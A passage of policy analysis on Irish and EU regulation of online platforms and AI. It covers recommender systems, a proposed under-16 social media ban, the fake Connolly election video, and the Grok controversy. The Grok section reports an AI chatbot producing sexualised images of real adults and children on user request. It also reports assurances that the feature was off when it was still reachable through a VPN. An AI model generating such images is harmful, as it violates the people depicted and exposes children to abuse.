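Violent news footage, such as the video of Charlie Kirk's murder that Deputy Keogh raised at the same hearing, is harder to control. An age check can hide a video only once the platform knows it is violent, and by then many children may have watched it. The 2023 draft would have required uploaders to identify such videos. But it would also have let platforms use a content warning instead of an age check if the uploader said the video was meant to contribute to civic discourse, which someone posting footage of a political killing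 could easily have claimed.

### What the committees asked for

Two committees later asked for stronger rules on recommender systems than the regulator had proposed. According to RTÉ, the AI Committee's first interim report, in December 2025, made 85 recommendations, including that recommender systems be off by default. Ryan had asked for something similar in 2024.

The media committee went further on 13 May 2026, eight days after the regulator opened the Meta cases. It wanted platforms to turn recommender algorithms off completely for under-18s and off by default for adults, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee calls for limits on social media algorithms*. It also wanted to ban infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so that users never reach the end, and to restrict or ban autoplay. MLex reported that the committee saw platforms' design and business models, as well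 as users' behaviour, as causes of harm.

Its recommendations for strengthening the regulator include wider investigatory powers, deadlines for platforms to respond and higher fines under the Online Safety Code. Higher maximum fines might worry companies more, but they would not by themselves speed up investigations.

The recommendation for children would be difficult to apply literally. The DSA's definition of a recommender system includes the ranking of search results, so a law that disabled every such system for children could stop them from searching a platform usefully. Committee chair Alan Kelly seems to have meant something narrower. In RTÉ's *Social media ban for children would be 'quickly' evaded*, he objected to continuous scrolling and to profiling that companies use to sell products. A ban on profiling children would address much of that without affecting ordinary search.

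Turning recommendations off for children would require platforms to know who is a child. If adults could switch recommendations back on, a child who gave a false date of birth could too. The committee called for age assurance that protects privacy, which might help. Turning profiling off by default for everyone would depend less on age checks, because it would protect any child who did not change the setting.

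Kelly preferred EU legislation but said Ireland should act alone if necessary. An Irish law, including the Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2026, would face the legal problem that TikTok had raised about the code. Ireland would also have to notify the European Commission of technical rules for online services before adopting them, as the regulator did with the code. For the largest platforms, changing EU law is probably the surer route.

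### The proposed ban for under-16s

The media committee declined to recommend a ban on social media for under-16s, although the Government wanted one. Members agreed, so there was no vote. Kelly told RTÉ that no expert witness had recommended a ban and that children's organisations such as CyberSafeKids did not think it would work. Kelly also said children could get around a ban with a VPN, which hides a user's location. The Irish Examiner reported that Sinéad Gibney of the Social Democrats feared regulators and governments would put a great deal of effort into something that would fail.

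The VPN argument against a ban is less decisive than Kelly suggested. A child who used a VPN to appear to be in a country without a ban could also escape an Irish rule on recommender systems. Some children would not bother with a VPN, so a ban could still reduce use. *Australia's ban on social media for under-16s has jolted EU* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the ban's early results were mixed. The committee made a better argument, that a ban might push some children towards less regulated services. Sinn Féin made the same argument in June, according to Finn's *Sinn Féin says under-16 ban may drive teens to 'darker, unregulated, corners'* (2026).

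Patrick O'Donovan, then communications minister, had told the Dáil that he wanted an EU-wide restriction but would ask the Government to approve a national one if that failed. In June he said it would be "embarrassing" for the EU if Ireland had to act alone, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland ready to restrict social media for children even without EU agreement* (2026). Taoiseach (prime minister) Micheál Martin and his deputy, Simon Harris, were more cautious that month. After the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced plans for a ban, they said the Government was considering one, Finn reported, although Harris had already expressed support.

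By July, O'Donovan wanted restrictions in place by the end of 2026. In September he was still asking other member states to agree, as The Irish Times reported in *Children need EU states to agree on social media ban, says O’Donovan* (2026).

A week later, the EU proposed the Kids Act, which would restrict social media accounts for under-15s, introduce age verification and limit addictive features, according to Murphy's *EU Kids Act* (2026). It could give O'Donovan much of what he wanted and meet some of the media committee's demands. However, its age limit is a year lower than his, so its account restrictions would not cover 15-year-olds.

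The EU plan also includes 90-day fast-track investigations, according to The Irish Times' *‘Children are constantly doom scrolling’* (2026). These would be shorter than the Irish regulator's Meta investigations, which had already been open for more than four months.

The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the Kids Act before it became law, which usually takes well over a year, so an EU restriction was very unlikely to meet O'Donovan's deadline. By November, Peter Burke was the minister responsible for the regulator. An EU or Irish age limit would probably need checks when people open accounts, which the regulator declined to require in 2024.

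## Deepfakes, generative AI and elections

When Godfrey first appeared before the media committee in September 2023, he did not expect the AI Act, the EU law governing those who develop and deploy AI systems, to concern the regulator much. Five months later, according to the Oireachtas transcript, Hodnett told the Children's Committee that platforms would have to deal with harmful and illegal content, "AI-generated or otherwise", under the Online Safety Code and the DSA.

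Under the rule, moderators do not have to work out whether an abusive image is real before they remove it. But the rule covers only what people post on a platform, and the code was not written for conversations between children and chatbots. Some of Hodnett's worries were about AI systems themselves. She said companies had put generative AI into chatbots and games and had even offered it as "a friend on social media", and that children might trust it too much or get unsafe or false information from it. She noted that the EU was adopting a separate AI Act, and said AI would work for children only if its designers put them first.

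### The 2024 European elections

On 20 March 2024 Godfrey spoke to the EU Affairs Committee about disinformation and the coming European elections. Most of his evidence concerned guidelines that the European Commission was drafting for very large platforms. Two of the many measures he described concerned AI: platforms should make deepfakes distinguishable and monitor how well their AI tools inform people. They should also label political advertising, work with fact-checkers, enforce rules against impersonating candidates and make disinformation less prominent in feeds.

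Deputy Brendan Howlin asked how the regulator could combat disinformation if it had no role in deciding what counted as disinformation. Godfrey answered that platforms had to identify and label it, and that the regulator should not interfere with legitimate political debate. Howlin also saw no point in correcting a falsehood after polling day. Godfrey conceded that any enforcement would come after the elections, and from the European Commission. He hoped the prospect of a fine would make platforms act sooner. Deputy Ó Murchú feared that a "post-match analysis" would come after some people had already lost.

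The committee's chair doubted that guidelines had any force. According to the Oireachtas transcript, Godfrey said a platform that ignored them would not automatically break the law, but that ignoring them could indicate it had failed to reduce risks, which could lead to a large fine. That is a fair account of how the guidelines work, but it does not answer the objection about timing.

The fastest intervention Godfrey described came before the regulator had any powers over platforms. On the day of the Dublin stabbings in November 2023, it contacted platforms around lunchtime, hours before the riots, to warn that people might share disturbing footage or use the attack to incite hatred. Godfrey also corrected reports that Ireland had then triggered a formal DSA mechanism, explaining that the regulator had only invited the European Commission to its meetings with the companies.

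Senator Sharon Keogan, by contrast, feared censorship and asked what prevented political bias among the regulator's staff and among fact-checkers. The chair made her withdraw an allegation of bias. Godfrey said the regulator recruited under standard public-service rules and was neither a censor nor a fact-checker. There was little evidence yet for her fear or for Howlin's. The contact centre had received 261 contacts in its first month, nine of them about possible DSA breaches, and few people had complained about disinformation.

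Coimisiún na Meán did not give evidence when the media committee took up disinformation again on 16 October 2024. The Oireachtas' *State Response to Online Disinformation and Media and Digital Literacy* (2024) lists Media Literacy Ireland, a network the regulator funds, among the witnesses. Another witness, Edel McGinley of the Hope and Courage Collective, which helps communities counter hate and disinformation, welcomed the regulator's new powers but called the coming Online Safety Code "new and untested".

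### The fake Connolly video

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, someone posted an AI-generated video, made to look like an RTÉ News clip, in which the candidate Catherine Connolly announced her withdrawal. Connolly won the election.

Art O'Leary, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, told the AI Committee on 18 November that his staff spotted the video at 10.30pm and contacted Meta before midnight, and that the company had suspended the account by morning (the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*). O'Leary was happy with that speed. But he acknowledged that the video itself survived online, The Irish Times' *AI likely to be used to organise and undermine next general election* (2025) reported. Abeba Birhane, who directs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, later noted that it had drawn tens of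 thousands of views on Facebook before its removal (The Irish Times' *AI-produced material online threatens to ‘erode the foundations of democratic life’* (2026)). A fake can therefore spread widely even when the authorities notice it quickly, though view counts don't measure how many people believed it.

O'Leary's organisation got the account suspended, although it has no regulatory authority over platforms. Godfrey told the same hearing that his organisation, the regulator with that authority, had also contacted platforms but had not asked them to remove the video. Its role was to establish whether they had acted appropriately, and it was still evaluating that a month later, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. It would send its evaluation to the European Commission. Godfrey had outlined this procedure in March 2024, and it still had the weakness Howlin had identified.

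Godfrey identified a gap in the rules. Broadcasters must present news impartially, but no similar duty applies to social media feeds or "to the output of AI chatbots". The regulator already decides complaints that a particular programme was unfair. Doing the same for a chatbot would be much harder, since it can give each user a different answer that nobody else sees.

### The Grok controversy

Within weeks the committees had a larger problem with Grok, an AI chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images of adults and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images showed children, a figure it takes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

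On 8 January the regulator said it was engaging with the European Commission (Law Society Gazette's *CnaM ‘engaging with EU’ on Grok concerns* (2026)). Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI, met X and the regulator the following week. According to The Irish Times' *‘Concerns remain’ around Grok despite X’s assurances, says Minister* (2026), she said X had accepted that content available since 24 December was outside Irish law and hinted that the regulator might act in "days rather than weeks". The European Commission acted instead, opening a formal investigation on 26 January.

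X had by then assured the Irish authorities that it had switched the function off "globally". Deputy Paul Murphy of People Before Profit told the AI Committee this was untrue. He said anyone in Ireland who used a VPN to connect through Paris could still make the images, according to The Journal. Smyth told the same hearing that she would ideally like to be able to shut such a service down immediately. She had also asked her officials to raise possible changes to the AI Act with the European Commission (RTÉ's *X failed to conduct adequate 'risk assessment' on Grok, cttee told*).

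### The gap Godfrey described

Godfrey appeared before the AI Committee on 24 February. He would not discuss Grok itself because the regulator was assisting the European Commission's investigation, so he talked about the law.

He said such images were already illegal and platforms had to remove them when someone reported them. The Law Society reported that the largest platforms also had to reduce the risk of such images appearing. A person who used an AI system to make them was committing a crime, but RTÉ quoted him as saying it was "not a criminal offence under Irish law to deploy an AI system" for that use. The AI Act puts duties on companies that develop and deploy AI rather than on the people who type the prompts, but at that time it did not specifically forbid those companies to offer a system that could undress people in images.

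Godfrey's statement about users applies most clearly to child sexual abuse material and to images that someone shares. Ireland's 2020 law on harmful communications mainly targets people who record, publish or threaten to publish intimate images, so a fake of an adult that its maker keeps private is a harder case. Spearman reports in *Call to fast track Bill to criminalise AI deepfakes* that the AI Committee's chair, Malcolm Byrne, had already called on the Government to fast-track his own bill, which would make it a crime to misuse a person's voice or image for malign purposes. Such a law might catch more users, but it would not by itself close the gap Godfrey described, which concerned the companies.

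Godfrey made two suggestions, both using categories already in the AI Act. The Act bans a short list of practices outright, such as AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful actions. He thought it worth adding to this list systems "capable of producing intimate imagery of real people without their consent" or child sexual abuse material, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Changes to make online world safer have ‘not been sufficient’*.

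The Act's second category is "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies may sell them but must manage their risks, document how they work and allow for human oversight. Godfrey suggested widening this category to cover more chatbots and generative tools, such as AI therapists. A company would then have to address a therapy chatbot's dangers before launching it. The suggestion went well beyond Hodnett's 2024 rule because it would regulate the AI system whether or not anyone posted its output.

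Godfrey warned members against thinking only about nudification. Generative AI could also produce deepfakes that incite hatred or violence, and scam adverts in which a public figure seems to endorse a product. In his opening statement, quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Regulator to recommend ban of AI 'nudification' systems*, he said companies that deploy these systems should expect misuse and build in safeguards.

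Deputy Sinéad Gibney of the Social Democrats asked about the regulator's current powers. Godfrey replied that it was not a censor and could not order the immediate takedown of content. In March 2024 he had also said it was not a censor, to reassure members who feared for political speech. That is less reassuring to someone whose faked nude is circulating, because the objection to censorship has little force when the image is plainly illegal. Even the limited power he had described in 2023, to step in over urgent and severe harm, falls well short of the immediate shutdown Smyth wanted.

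### The charge that the regulator sat back

Hodnett appeared before the media committee the next day. RTÉ reported that she called Grok's ability to make sexualised images "horrendous" and said that 31 of the 530 contacts the regulator had received so far in 2026 (about 6%) were about it. That share is a poor measure of the scale of the problem, since victims of a crime are more likely to go to the police than to the regulator. By mid-January the police had 200 investigations under way into suspected child abuse material on X.

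She said the regulator was responding by working with the European Commission on the investigation into X. Deputy Joanna Byrne objected that this let the regulator "sit back".

The charge is mostly wrong under the DSA, because the central complaint against X was that it had failed to assess and reduce the risks of Grok, and the European Commission is responsible for enforcing those duties.

The Commission's proceedings did not stop the regulator from using the Online Safety Code. In late January the regulator confirmed that it had not opened an investigation into X under the code, according to the Irish Examiner's *Media watchdog asked to explain 'unacceptable' decision not to investigate X*. Smyth had told the AI Committee that the regulator was conducting its own investigation. The regulator said the DSA was the most effective way to deal with the problem because it requires platforms to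 assess risks before they launch new features. Independent senator Lynn Ruane called this reasoning "unacceptable" and said the regulator was choosing not to use its powers. Godfrey had acknowledged that the regulator had "more powers" to demand information under the code than under the DSA.

The regulator had a stronger legal argument that it did not give. The EU directive behind the code is concerned with video, and many of the Grok images were stills, so a case under the code might have covered only part of the material. The European Commission's case also did not prevent another Irish authority from acting. In the week before the hearings, the Data Protection Commission, which enforces a separate EU law on personal data, opened its own inquiry into X over the images.

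Byrne was therefore right that the regulator had an option it did not use. But its investigations take so long that using that option may not have protected anyone sooner.

### The EU ban on nudification

The AI Act now contains a ban close to the one Godfrey suggested. The European Commission did not include it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments it proposed in November 2025. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They did so within weeks of Godfrey's evidence, but governments had been under pressure since January and Smyth had already raised the idea, so Godfrey was probably supporting a change already under way. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, led the work in Parliament (Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps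 takes effect after McNamara-led push*).

The EU ban on AI systems that create non-consensual sexual deepfakes has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video or audio that an AI system generates or alters to depict a recognisable person's intimate parts, or to depict that person in a sexually explicit act, without their consent. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) paraphrases the required standard as "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. Companies may not put such a system on the EU market or use it, and risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

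Godfrey's wording would have covered any system "capable of" producing the images, which could include almost every general image generator. The final text is narrower and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), covers systems designed to produce such images and systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible because they lack "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards". A company with good filters can therefore keep selling an image generator even if someone occasionally manages to misuse it.

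| | Law when Godfrey gave evidence | Law since 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person who makes or shares the image | Criminal law applies, most clearly to sharing and to images of children | The AI Act ban does not reach purely personal use |
| Platform where it appears | Must act on reports; the largest must also reduce the risk | The same |
| Company that supplies the AI system | No specific ban | Banned if designed for this or without reasonable safeguards |

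The ban does not make supplying such a system a crime in itself, so the gap in criminal law that Godfrey described may remain. It also may not cover some of the images that started the controversy. Many Grok users asked for images of people in bikinis or underwear, and whether the ban covers these depends on how regulators and courts interpret "intimate parts".

In early December, a day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticised lawmakers for rushing the ban through and for letting companies export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

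Godfrey's suggestion on high-risk systems has fared worse. According to ComplexDiscovery, the same package postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Even if the EU classed AI therapists as high-risk, their makers would not have to comply with those rules for at least another year.

The scam adverts Godfrey mentioned fall under the DSA instead. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from them. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions adverts in which AI-generated content impersonates public figures, the example he gave. Meta can still contest the finding.

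The European Commission's Grok investigation had no outcome by the same date, more than ten months after it began. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If the Commission disagrees, other platforms could leave their own chatbots out of their risk reports.

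### The regulator's role under the AI Act

In February Hodnett told the media committee that her office would take on responsibilities under the AI Act, including for prohibited practices. The nudification ban did not yet exist, so it is unclear from her statement who will enforce it in Ireland. The state has divided the work under the Act among 15 authorities, according to an editorial in The Irish Times (2026). A new national AI Office coordinates them, and the Government appointed its board in August (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026).

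The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 provides the legal framework. In early July, Smyth presented it as essential to protecting citizens while supporting innovation (Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026)). President Connolly, who was the target of the fake video, later signed it into law (President of Ireland's *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*).

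While the bill was still in draft, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission warned the Enterprise Committee that ministers would have too much control over the AI Office and that the oversight system lacked resources (IHREC's *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026)). Resources matter more now that the ban depends on whether a company's safeguards are good enough, because someone has to test those safeguards. Godfrey had told the AI Committee that the regulator struggled to recruit technical experts because it competes with the private sector for them.
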